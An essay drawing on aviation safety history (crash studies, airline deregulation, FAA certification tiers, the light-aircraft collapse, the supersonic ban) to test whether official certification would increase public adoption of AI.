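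The last column of the table suggests why recent safety improvements might not have attracted many passengers. The fall in risk between the 1970s and the latest period was worth about $28 per flight to the imagined traveler, while the fall between the last two periods was worth 54 cents. By comparison, IATA (2026), in its June financial outlook, expects the average return fare in 2026 to be $462, about $165 less than in 2016 after inflation.

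Real travelers are more frightened than this one. In a survey of 30 common risks described in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the economist Savage's review of why airlines don't compete on safety, people dreaded commercial aviation most, far more than handguns or motorcycles. They expected any crash to kill them and knew they could do nothing to prevent it. If dread made a traveler weigh the risk ten times as heavily, a flight in the 1970s would have felt about $290 more expensive in today's money, which could have kept many people at home. So the trust claim is more plausible for the early decades of jet travel than for the recent ones.

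### What passengers did after crashes

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The FAA then withdrew the DC-10's certificate, which grounded every plane of that type. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) tested whether passengers avoided the DC-10 once it was flying again by comparing airlines' market shares before and after the crash, correcting for other differences between routes. They found no detectable resistance to flying on a DC-10 less than a year after the accident. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the economics of airline safety, Rose (1991) points out that airlines might have won passengers back with discounts, since Barnett and Lofaso had no data on fares.

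Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, used reservations from travel agencies in five states to study how travelers responded to the 1989 crash of a United DC-10. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 still flew but chose another type of aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were back to within 10% of the level the researchers would have expected without the crash, although airlines had not cut fares on DC-10 flights.

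Passengers might also avoid an airline after one of its planes crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared each American airline's traffic after an accident with the traffic they predicted it would have had without one. They found little or no effect in the years before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that the airline lost a total of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it in the first two months. Passengers had more airlines to choose from after 1978, which may explain the change. But Rose notes that the estimate is only marginally significant, so chance could also explain it.

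Passengers reacted more strongly in Taiwan. According to Savage, a study of Taiwanese airlines from 1981 to 1999 found that an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and other airlines temporarily lost 5%. This supports the argument that one company's crash can frighten its rivals' customers. In the United States, by contrast, rivals may have carried 1% more passengers for a month after the eight worst crashes in Borenstein and Zimmerman's later period.

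The 737 MAX should have been a good modern test, but passengers had little chance to show whether they would avoid it. Regulators soon grounded the plane, and by the time it flew again, in late 2020, the pandemic had cut world air travel by about 60% from the year before. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, mentions that travel sites let people avoid Boeing planes. Some customers must have wanted that option, but this doesn't show how many used it. Airlines kept ordering the MAX after the crashes, which suggests they didn't expect passengers to refuse to board.

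Traffic in 2025 is also hard to interpret. North American airlines grew more slowly than those of any other region after the January collision over the Potomac, but Asia-Pacific airlines grew by 7.7% in the year of the Air India disaster. Annual traffic also depends on fares, incomes and the number of planes available. IATA (2026) attributed a 1.7% year-on-year fall in world traffic in June 2026 to weak domestic markets in China, the United States and Japan and to disruption in the Middle East.

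Polls suggest that people who already fly still think flying is safe despite recent crashes. In April 2026, IATA polled 6,500 people in 15 countries, and 91% said flying is safe and 85% said it is safer than ever. But everyone in the poll had taken a trip in the past year, so it left out anyone too frightened to fly. IATA also has an obvious interest in the answer.

### September 11 and the cost of reassurance

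The attacks of September 11, 2001, had a much longer effect than any of these crashes. In *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Airline Demand*, Ito and Lee (2003) analyzed monthly data from 1986 to 2003 and found that U.S. demand fell by more than 30% at first. In November 2003 it was still down by about 7.4%, a drop that neither the economy nor the season could explain. The effect was smaller worldwide. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events on the Demand for International Scheduled Air Traffic*, a study of 443 airlines, found that terrorism in general barely affected traffic and that even September 11 had only a small effect on the industry as a whole.

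So fear can keep many people off planes for years, as the trust claim requires, but the claim also requires that official protection can bring them back. Congress tried this in November 2001, when it put federal employees in charge of screening passengers and ordered airports to screen all checked bags. Airports began the new screening on different dates, so *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) could compare airports that had started with those that had not.

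They found that baggage screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6%, and by about 9% on flights leaving the 50 busiest airports. Connecting passengers on the same flights, who did not have to go through screening again, flew as much as before. The drop was larger on short trips, where people could easily drive instead. Federal passenger screening had little effect on passenger numbers, although 59% of people in a 2004 poll said they felt safer with it. The researchers calculated that baggage screening cost airlines about $1.1 billion in revenue and probably led to more than 100 road deaths because some people drove instead of flying.

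This is the most direct evidence here of how a visible government safety measure affects demand, and it counts against the trust claim. But the study could easily have missed part of the benefit. If the new law reassured travelers nationwide, they would have flown more from every airport, including those that had not yet begun screening, and a comparison between airports would not detect the increase. The study is therefore a much better measure of the inconvenience of screening than of any reassurance. It also concerns airport security, which makes passengers wait in line, while most aircraft safety rules take none of their time.

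### Do passengers trust the system or ignore it?

Rose explains why a small drop in bookings after a crash is hard to interpret. A passenger who already knows that airliners occasionally crash learns little from another crash. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that an airline is careless, meaning that its flights are five times as likely as a normal airline's to have a fatal accident. If one of its planes then crashes, the odds that the airline is careless become five times higher, and the probability rises from 5% to about 21%. If a normal airline has a fatal accident once in 5.6 million flights, her estimate of this airline's risk goes from 1 in 4.7 million to 1 in 3.1 million. The risk has risen by about half, but it is still so small that she might reasonably keep her booking.

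Passengers might also keep their bookings after an accident because they never think about safety or don't know which type of plane they will be on. Rose concludes that a weak response to accidents is consistent either with a market that punishes careless airlines so effectively that none dares to be careless, or with one that hardly punishes them at all.

After the Sioux City crash, bookings had nearly recovered in two months, long before the NTSB usually finishes an investigation. Passengers may have trusted the investigators to find the cause, but it seems at least as likely that their fear faded with the news. They were almost certainly aware of the danger. In the year to September 1989, the New York Times ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets. That was 138 for every 1,000 deaths, compared with 2.3 for AIDS and 0.02 for cancer.

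The 1979 crash supports the trust claim somewhat more. The FAA grounded the DC-10 and later let it fly again, and passengers accepted it, as we would expect if they relied on the regulator's approval. But passengers also returned to the DC-10 in 1989, when the FAA had not grounded it, so the approval may not have been what persuaded them in 1979.

Small-town routes provide evidence about how people choose flights when no disaster is in the news. After 1978, many airlines stopped flying jets to small communities, and commuter airlines with smaller planes replaced them. Even the larger commuter airlines had 0.67 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the major airlines. On 60 routes where this happened, weekly departures more than doubled, trips had fewer stops, and more people seem to have flown. Some of them had previously driven, which was more dangerous than flying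 with either kind of airline. Still, passengers seem to have cared more about a convenient schedule than about the difference in risk, if they knew of it.

Every accident in these studies happened in an industry already under federal safety regulation. The studies measure how passengers react when a regulated system fails once, so they can't show how many people would fly if nobody inspected the planes. Passengers may ignore safety because regulators have made it reasonable to ignore. If so, the trust claim could be largely true even though no study of a single crash would reveal it. The closest unregulated comparison is American flying before 1927, which had too few passengers to settle the question.

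### Could the market keep airlines safe?

Some economists think customers, investors and insurers discipline airlines well enough without regulators. Semmens (1988), in *Government Regulation of Air Safety May Be Hazardous to Your Health*, objected to news coverage that blamed economic deregulation for making flying less safe. He was right about the trend. According to Rose, accidents kept falling after 1978, roughly in line with the earlier trend. But Congress had ended only the economic regulation of airlines, and the FAA still enforced its safety rules. The decline therefore shows that airlines could compete on fares without becoming more dangerous, but it is weak evidence of what would happen without the FAA.

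Savage sets out the argument for market discipline as a formula. Let S be the probability that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) what the airline spends on prevention to achieve it, and D what a crash costs the airline. Its expected cost of safety per flight is then:

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

An airline that wanted only to minimize this cost would keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the crash losses it would prevent. A larger D would make the airline safer. The airline might add even more precautions if passengers would pay extra for a safer flight, but they would have to be able to tell which flights were safer.

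Passengers can seldom tell how safe an airline is. Crashes are so rare that an airline's record is little guide to how careful it is, and Savage observes that an airline can't easily advertise its safety without reminding people that planes crash. Good service is a poor guide too. One study of nine major American airlines found no correlation between service complaints and safety problems. If passengers can't tell, an airline that spends more on safety gets no reward, and one that secretly spends less can keep charging the normal fare, perhaps for years, before anything goes wrong.

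Passengers could have learned little from past crashes about the safety of the new airlines that entered the American market after 1978. Barnett and a colleague found that, from 1979 to 1986, the risk of death on 19 new jet airlines was 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. Yet 16 of the 19 had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each. Other studies that counted all accidents found the new airlines no worse than the old ones, so even researchers with the complete figures disagreed about how dangerous the new airlines were.

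Crashes cost airlines money. Rose reviews a study by Mitchell and Maloney of 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987. When the pilots were at fault, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3% in two days, a loss of about $31 million in 1990 dollars. Shares fell only about half as much when the airline was not at fault, although the difference could be due to chance. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the loss after crashes where the pilots were at fault. Insurers can therefore put some pressure on airlines that passengers can't, because they have better information and charge careless airlines more.

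Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 62 accidents with passengers aboard and found that the airline's shares lost an average of about $12 million in value, in 1990 dollars. The loss was statistically significant but small compared with the harm an accident does to society. Even at $2 million per life, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society $200 million. Airlines also insure themselves against most of the direct costs, so their own loss is smaller than the true cost of a crash.

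Their estimates of lost ticket revenue are much larger, more than $100 million per accident for the period after deregulation. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, estimate losses of about $40 million in demand and $4.5 million in share value, a similar gap. If that many passengers had stayed away, share prices should have fallen further. Either investors underestimated the damage or, more likely, the traffic estimates are too high. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share price movements after accidents but attributed them to investors who treat airline stocks as short-term investments. They concluded that these costs do not directly motivate airlines to be safer.

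Manufacturers have had the largest losses, but mostly when regulators stepped in. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10% of its market value in the four days after the 1979 crash and another 10% when the FAA withdrew the plane's certificate. After the Sioux City crash, when the FAA did not ground the plane, the company's shares moved with the market. Boeing's losses on the 737 MAX were larger, and most of them came from the grounding that governments ordered. The regulator's decision created much of the market penalty in these cases, so it makes little sense to treat regulation and market discipline as alternatives.

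Rose gives two further reasons to think that markets alone would not make flying safe enough. First, she studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate fell by more than 15% the following year. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines, which suggests that some companies cut back on safety when money is short. Second, the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines on pilot qualifications, training and maintenance in 1978. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mainly because fewer accidents were caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, but the new rules did address these causes.

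The industry also has a private form of certification. IATA audits airlines' safety practices and reports that airlines on its audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit probably helps, but airlines that can pass it also tend to be larger and better funded, and almost all of them are licensed by a government as well.

Fear of flying may therefore have shaped the industry more through politics than through ticket sales. Passengers came back to the DC-10 within weeks, but Congress rewrote aviation law after crashes that killed a senator or drew heavy press coverage. Rose suggests that the national preoccupation with air safety may ultimately explain the high standards of American airlines.

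### AI spread before anyone certified it

The United States had federal aviation licensing from 1927, when American airlines carried fewer than 9,000 passengers a year. AI reached more than a billion people without such licensing. Its mass adoption therefore did not require official approval, so the trust claim, in the strong form Josephine Teo makes about flying, is false for AI.

People can try a chatbot for almost nothing, and a bad answer usually does them little harm, so they learn from experience what it is good at. Airline passengers can't learn about safety this way, because thousands of uneventful flights look the same on a careful airline as on a careless one. AI users therefore have less need than passengers for a regulator to vouch for everyday reliability. But they are in a worse position than passengers when it comes to rare and severe failures, because no amount of satisfactory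 use would reveal whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

Safety could still affect what people use AI to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not let it manage a pension, and a hospital or bank has to answer to others if a system fails. In the Brookings Institution commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) write that business leaders want ways to hold AI developers liable for security failures that harm customers. Similarly, airlines know far more about aircraft than their passengers do, and they rely on contracts and technical staff as well as the FAA's approval when they buy planes from Boeing. If certification increases the use of AI, it will probably do so first among organizations like these.

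### Who gets hurt

A person who is afraid of flying can stay home and avoid nearly all the danger. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Passengers therefore have a strong personal reason to care about safety, even if they seldom act on it, and an airline that scares them risks losing their business.

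By contrast, the AI harms that worry regulators most could fall on people who have never used AI. Beier and MacCarthy want rules to focus on cyberattacks against infrastructure, the design of new pathogens and systems that escape human control. A user who cancels a subscription because of these dangers gives up something useful and is hardly any safer, so someone can be very frightened of AI and still use it every day. For the same reason, a certificate showing that a model can't help terrorists would give its buyer little private benefit, however valuable it might be to everyone else.

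Aviation offers a small example of the same problem. Barnett and his co-author estimated that Covid infections caught on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, according to MIT News. They estimated about 1,200 deaths in the United States before vaccines became widely available, mostly among people who had caught the virus from passengers. Barnett calculated these deaths separately from the long-term safety record, which measures the danger to passengers. If aviation had mainly endangered people who weren't on board, passengers' confidence would have been a poor guide to whether it was safe enough.

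Market pressure is therefore likely to do even less to limit severe AI risks than it does to keep airlines safe. This strengthens the case for regulation. But this argument for regulation is about protecting people outside the market, and it doesn't imply that protecting them will persuade more people to buy AI.

### Can an industry outgrow public hostility?

Mukunda argues in his July 2026 column that the public distrusts AI so deeply that the industry has no long-term future without regulation. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 67% of Americans expressed little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI well, and Johns Hopkins University research that found even Americans who use AI daily and like it want the government to regulate it. Beier and MacCarthy similarly claim that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust and allow the technology to flourish.

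The Johns Hopkins finding is evidence against the idea that distrust is holding back demand, since these people want regulation and use AI anyway. Mukunda's political argument is stronger, because hostile voters can restrict an industry even if its customers are content. He expects a public that wants regulation to get it eventually, and thinks the industry should help build a good regulator now instead of waiting for a bad one.

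He also relies on the claim that regulation gives companies certainty. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital over many years, and he says they can plan around rules they dislike but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim. He therefore worries about *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decision of June 29, 2026, that lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies at will. A regulator that finds a favored company's model unsafe could have its leader fired for saying so. In his newsletter he has supported letting states add their own AI rules, yet in the column he calls rules that vary from state to state a "nightmare" for the industry.

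Mukunda uses Boeing as a warning because the company had lobbied for a more relaxed FAA before the MAX crashes. The example supports his point that weak oversight does harm, but it is less convincing as evidence that weak oversight drives customers away, since airlines kept buying the plane.

Certification reassures people only if they trust the body that grants it. If two-thirds of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI, as the Pew figure suggests, a federal certificate would at first reassure few people, and the agency would have to earn their confidence by catching dangerous models and explaining failures. Mukunda accepts this, and much of his column is about how hard it will be to hire and protect the experts who could do that work. He doubts that a researcher who can earn $1.5 million at an AI company will take a $150,000 government job that no longer offers independence.

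## What else made air travel grow, and where did regulation hold flying back?

Flying became much safer after 1958, but it also became faster and far cheaper, and Americans became richer. Each of those other changes would have increased air travel even if the accident rate had stayed the same. Safety rules also cost money. Airlines could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of passengers, but the makers of small private planes had far fewer customers.

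### Jets, fares and incomes

Domestic airlines flew about 14 times as many passenger-miles in 1996 as in 1960, while the American economy grew to about 3.3 times its 1960 size, according to *Transportation by air* (Goodman, 2000). The share of American adults who had ever flown on an airliner rose from 49% in 1971 to 81% in 1997. Goodman, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, thinks the main reason was probably that tickets kept getting cheaper after inflation.

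Jets drove much of the growth in air travel in the 1960s. A faster plane makes more trips in a day with the same crew, and jet fuel then cost about half as much as the gasoline that piston engines burned. Passengers also liked the shorter trips. The average airliner grew from 66 seats in 1960 to 146 in 1978, so more travelers shared the cost of each flight. Goodman considers the wide-body jets of 1969 the last change to the airplane that had a major economic effect. Airline output, which includes cargo, grew by 14.3% a year in the 1960s and by 6% a year in the 1970s.

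Borenstein and Rose (2007) give figures in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* that allow a rough estimate of how much growth lower fares can explain. They assume that a 1% fall in fares raises traffic by about 1.5% in the long run. The table applies that assumption to the average inflation-adjusted fare per mile.

| Period | Change in real fare per year | Growth in traffic per year | Growth that lower fares would explain | Left for all other causes |
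|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1976 | −2.2% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 1976–1986 | −3.4% | 8.2% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| 1986–2006 | −2.5% | 3.5% | 3.8% | None |

The last column combines the effects of rising incomes, a growing population, faster planes and better safety. In the first decade, the economy grew by roughly 3% a year. If that growth raised air travel at the same rate, nearly three percentage points a year would remain for speed, safety and everything else. That remainder may be too high, because people tend to spend a larger share of their income on travel as they get richer. In the two decades after 1986, lower fares alone could account for all the growth in air travel.

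These estimates depend on how strongly demand is assumed to respond to fares. If the response was weaker, other causes would explain more of the growth. The estimates also don't establish whether people would have bought cheap tickets if flying had stayed as dangerous as in the 1930s. Still, they fit Goodman's view that safety "may be a factor" in the growth of flying, and that most of its effect probably came in the early decades, when accident rates fell fastest.

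Incomes also affect air travel in the short run. Airlines cut jobs much more deeply than other employers in the recessions between 1980 and 1991, which Goodman attributes partly to people giving up optional trips. Airline output grew every year from 1948 to the mid-1970s except 1975, when a recession was ending.

### Public money

Governments supported flying with mail contracts and lighted routes before the Second World War, and they still pay for airports and air traffic control. Aviation received 8% of the $626 billion that American governments spent on transportation and water infrastructure in 2023, or about $50 billion, according to USAFacts' *How much does the government spend on transportation and water infrastructure?* (2026). Ticket taxes fund part of that, so it isn't all a subsidy.

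Some of this spending improved both safety and convenience. Radio navigation and air traffic control reduced accidents and made schedules more reliable by letting airlines fly in worse weather. Travelers who never think about crashes still benefit from reliable schedules, so it is hard to say how much of the resulting growth came from safety.

The timing suggests that public investment often followed traffic. Federal capital spending on air traffic control began to rise in the early 1980s and peaked in fiscal 1995 at almost $9.1 billion in 2023 dollars, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Update*. Flying had grown fastest decades earlier. Eno warns that the decline in spending since 1995 may be smaller than it looks, because the inflation adjustment relies on prices of things like pavement and steel, while electronics have become much cheaper.

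### Congress freed fares and kept the safety rules

In the 1960s, the FAA enforced airline safety rules, and a separate federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares, routes and entry to the market. Borenstein and Rose write that the industry had "succeeded" in getting this protective system in 1938. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to start an airline, and the board approved none of them.

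Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed by flying more often, and by the early 1970s more than half their seats were empty. The board also refused to let airlines with older, slower planes charge less, which pushed them to buy new aircraft sooner. Economic regulation therefore probably sped up the adoption of jets while keeping fares higher than they needed to be.

The board did not control airlines that flew only within California, though the FAA did. In the mid-1960s, Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco on a modern turboprop. Airlines under the board's control charged at least $24.65 between Boston and Washington, which are only 59 miles farther apart. The California route was then the busiest in the world. Michael Levine, an economist who studied it, argued that competition was a large part of the reason.

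Congress ended control of domestic fares and routes with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Alfred Kahn, the economist who had led the Civil Aeronautics Board toward this change, reported that the average fare per mile fell 30% after inflation between 1976 and 1990. He acknowledged that fares had been falling for decades before that, largely because of jets.

Economists disagree about how much of the later fall came from deregulation. One method compares actual fares with a formula that the board used to set fares before 1978 and that the government still updates for costs. In 2005, passengers paid about 30% less than the formula, which implies a gain to them of about $28 billion that year. But Borenstein and Rose point out that the formula assumes planes fly 55% full, and by 2005 they were 77% full. If 80% of an airline's costs don't depend on the number of passengers, spreading them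 over 40% more people gives:

1 − (0.2 + 0.8/1.4) = 0.23

The formula fare would then be 23% lower, and the gain would shrink by 72%, to about $8 billion.

In *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?*, Richards (2007) found little evidence of savings until just before the terrorist attacks of 2001, and no faster growth in traffic after deregulation than before it. Even before 1978, passengers paid only about 85% of the formula fare on average, because many had discounts. By contrast, a study that Goodman cites attributes 58% of the fall in fares from 1978 to 1993 to deregulation.

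Richards is right that the trends hardly changed, but they may have continued for a new reason. Planes stopped getting much bigger and faster in the 1970s, so fares might well have stopped falling without some other pressure on costs. Airlines saved money by filling more seats, using computers to vary prices, and routing passengers through hub airports. Competition probably pushed them to do so, although a regulator might have achieved the same result in other ways.

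Both opponents of regulation and supporters of safety rules can fairly cite the airline deregulation of 1978. The economic rules had kept out new airlines and kept fares high for the benefit of existing companies. After deregulation, fares fell and traffic grew, while every airline still had to meet the FAA's safety requirements. Goodman notes that no important party seriously considered ending the safety rules.

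### Did competition make airlines less safe?

Critics of deregulation had predicted that airlines would cut spending on maintenance and training, and that accidents would rise. Rose reviews several studies that looked for this effect. One estimated that the chance of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–1978 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–1986. Most of this drop can't be due to deregulation, since safety had been improving for decades, but it rules out a large decline in safety.

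Another study sorted accidents by the event that started them. Between the 1970s and the first years of deregulation, total accidents per million departures fell by 54%, and accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. If airlines had been cutting corners, equipment failures and pilot errors should have caused a growing share of accidents, but the share caused by equipment failures shrank. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines found that mechanics overhauled them less often after 1978, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may have been maintaining engines more often than they needed to before then.

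An article published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favors deregulation, reports that its author and the economist William Shughart found no harmful effect of deregulation on deaths per passenger-mile from 1964 to 1986. Agreement among studies with different data and methods is more persuasive than any one of them. However, Rose's review dates from 1991, and accident rates in the last four years it covered were slightly above the earlier trend, so it was too early then to rule out a slow decline in standards.

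Cheaper tickets may also have saved lives by leading people to fly instead of drive. Two economists estimated that deregulation led Americans to drive 43 billion fewer miles a year, which would have prevented about 1,700 road deaths annually. Rose doubts this, because it would mean former drivers accounted for most of the growth in air travel. But even a shift one-fifth as large would have saved more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. A safety rule that made flying much more expensive could therefore increase deaths by leading travelers to drive instead.

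### The safety continuum

The FAA asks most of airliners and progressively less of smaller aircraft, down to tiny ones that can hurt almost nobody but the pilot. It calls this the safety continuum. Dourado describes five levels, as they stood in late 2023:

| Aircraft | What the maker has to do | Who may fly it |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Get a type certificate under the strictest rules | Airline pilots |
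| Smaller certified planes, with up to 19 passengers | Get a type certificate under more flexible rules | Pilots with a private or recreational license |
| Light-sport aircraft | Follow standards that the industry agrees on, with no type certificate | Sport pilots, who need half the usual training |
| Experimental aircraft, which owners build themselves | Meet no particular construction standard | Pilots with at least a private license |
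| Ultralights under 254 pounds | Nothing | Anyone, by day and away from populated areas |

Airline passengers can't inspect the plane or choose the pilot, and a large plane can kill people on the ground. Someone who builds a small plane at home knows much more about the risk and mostly bears it alone. After several airliner crashes, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, and the law has since required the agency to put safety first. The FAA still accepts that overly strict certification can make flying more dangerous by keeping safer equipment off the market.

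The continuum also has an economic reason. Certification costs about the same whether a company sells ten planes or ten thousand. If a manufacturer spends $2 billion certifying an airliner and sells 2,000 of them, certification adds $1 million to the cost of each plane. If each plane makes 40,000 flights with 150 people aboard, that comes to about 17 cents per passenger.

Suppose another company spends only $20 million to certify a four-seat private plane and sells 400, or $50,000 per plane. An owner who flies it 100 hours a year for 20 years pays $25 per flight hour for certification, on top of fuel, insurance and maintenance. Certification costs this company a hundredth as much in total, but it matters far more to the buyer. If higher prices drive some buyers away, the company has to recover the cost from fewer planes and raise the price again.

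Looser rules for small and experimental aircraft also help the makers of airliners. Builders of experimental aircraft used composite materials for decades before Boeing made the 787 mostly out of them. Engineers can also gain experience on small aircraft before they work on airliners. Dourado thinks nuclear power has suffered from lacking a similar training ground, since American regulators license a university reactor that produces five watts of heat under the same framework as much larger reactors.

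### The collapse of light aircraft

American companies built roughly 17,800 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Over almost the same years, airline output grew by 5.5% a year. The FAA regulated both industries, so anyone who credits its rules with the airlines' growth also has to explain why light-aircraft production collapsed.

Dourado blames regulation for the stagnation of private flying. The government tightened certification for private planes in 1945 and again in 1965. Companies needed approval to introduce a better engine or cheaper instruments, which discouraged them from improving their designs. Dourado argues that if it makes sense to exempt more small planes from type certification now, it probably made sense decades ago, and he calls the stagnation "a direct result" of the FAA and its predecessors choosing the wrong policies for 70 years.

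The second tightening of the rules, in 1965, evidently still allowed a large industry, since production reached its 1978 level 13 years later. Something else must have changed around 1980, and there are several candidates.

Expensive fuel is one possible cause of the decline in light aircraft sales. Fuel prices climbed steeply until 1981, and two recessions between 1980 and 1982 also hurt sales, since flying was an expensive hobby. But the airlines' fuel costs per seat-mile had returned to roughly their earlier level by 1983, according to Richards, and light aircraft sales did not recover. Expensive fuel can explain the start of the decline much better than its length.

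Used planes were probably a more lasting problem. A well-kept light aircraft can fly for decades, and the boom of the 1970s left many of them. Manufacturers had changed their designs so little that a buyer in the 1980s could get nearly the same plane secondhand for much less money. Dourado describes a similar problem after the Second World War, when cheap military surplus made it hard to profit from new models. Certification may have contributed indirectly by making designs harder to improve, which left manufacturers competing with their own older planes.

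Manufacturers mostly blamed lawsuits. When an old plane crashed, the victims could sue the company that had built it, even if several owners had flown and repaired it since. Each company could face claims over every plane it had ever sold, and had to recover the cost of insurance and legal defense from the few it was still selling. Cessna, one of the largest manufacturers, stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, citing these costs.

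In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed building piston planes, which is good evidence that liability had mattered. Yet American production of light aircraft stayed below 3,000 a year for the rest of the decade, at most about a sixth of the 1978 figure. The law left companies exposed to claims over newer planes, and it did not address certification or the supply of used aircraft.

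Certification is therefore a weak explanation for the collapse but a stronger one for the failure to recover. It kept new designs expensive after the market had shrunk, when manufacturers had the fewest sales to cover the cost.

Pilots flew about six times as many hours in experimental amateur-built planes as in factory-built light-sport aircraft, although fatal accidents were about twice as frequent in the amateur-built planes in most years. Some of these pilots enjoy building planes, but others may have wanted the speed or extra seats that the light-sport rules did not allow. If so, the rules pushed them toward more dangerous aircraft.

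The FAA responded to this problem with a rule known as MOSAIC, finalized in July 2025. It removed the 1,320-pound weight limit for light-sport aircraft, which had discouraged sturdier airframes and emergency parachutes. It also raised the maximum speed from 120 to 250 knots and allowed airplanes with four seats instead of two. Manufacturers can sell these planes without a type certificate if they follow industry standards. The FAA hopes the looser rules will reduce deaths by leading pilots to choose these planes over experimental ones.

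The FAA justified the change partly by the safety record of light-sport aircraft, a category it created in 2004. This weakens Dourado's argument that the same policy would have been right decades earlier, because regulators then had no such record. The provisions for building the new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so it's too early to know whether they will revive sales.

### The supersonic ban

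The FAA has banned civilian planes from flying faster than sound over the United States since 1973, except with special permission. The ban was meant to protect people from sonic booms, not to prevent crashes. A plane flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that reaches the ground along its whole route, so people hear the boom even far from any airport.

In 1964, the FAA tested public reaction by producing eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that residents filed more than 5,000 damage claims. At first, 91% said they could live with the booms indefinitely, but the share fell to 73% by the end. The physicist William Shurcliff started a national campaign in 1967 against the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with government money. Congress stopped the funding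 in 1971, two years before the ban, partly because economists doubted that the plane would ever pay for itself.

The FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land limited speed rather than noise, so even a silent supersonic plane would have needed special permission. At the time, researchers couldn't say how much of a boom was acceptable, and the FAA acknowledged that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. The rule has still lasted more than 50 years, giving companies little reason to develop quieter designs for routes across the country.

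In June 2025, President Trump gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an operator would have to show that any sonic boom's pressure at the surface stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom produced about 2 pounds per square foot, some 18 times that limit. The ban stays in force until the FAA finalizes a replacement.

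The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would set a deadline for this, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. In August, the FAA also made environmental review easier for supersonic test flights, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). The president's order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

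The FAA says the main benefit will be "regulatory certainty," but the only benefit it puts a dollar value on is the paperwork that companies and the agency would save, about $2.4 million. It has decided not to wait for ICAO, which doesn't expect to finish an international noise standard until about 2031. A manufacturer could design a plane for American rules and then have to change it for other countries, which is the uncertainty that common standards are supposed to prevent.

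Popular Science objects that the FAA proposed the change before anyone had tested how communities react to the new technology. NASA built the X-59 research plane to make a soft thump instead of a boom. By late October 2026 it had flown more than 40 times, according to The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*, but the flights over communities to measure public reaction were still to come.

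The American ban on supersonic flight over land may have prevented little growth. Concorde could always cross the Atlantic, but only two airlines bought it, both state-owned when it entered service. No supersonic airliner has flown that route since 2003, though the ban doesn't stop anyone from building one for it. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*, an opinion piece by an enthusiast, identifies engines as the main obstacle. Boom, the company closest to a new supersonic airliner, has to develop its own engine because no established manufacturer would make one, and expects this to cost billions of dollars.

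Still, closing American skies made the potential market much smaller, and a company that must spend billions before its first sale needs a large one. The ban probably made a difficult business harder, but there is little reason to think it held back air travel as a whole, since most passengers care more about the fare than about saving a few hours.

### Driving became universal without becoming safe

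More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023, according to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. Driving is up to 1,000 times as deadly per passenger-mile as commercial flying, yet it is still how Americans do most of their traveling. From 1960 to 1996, travel by car and other private vehicles grew by 2.4 trillion passenger-miles, about six times as much as air travel did. So a product can reach almost everybody even if it kills many of its users. Drivers feel in control and often have no practical alternative, and governments spent $249 billion on roads in 2023, about five times what they spent on aviation.

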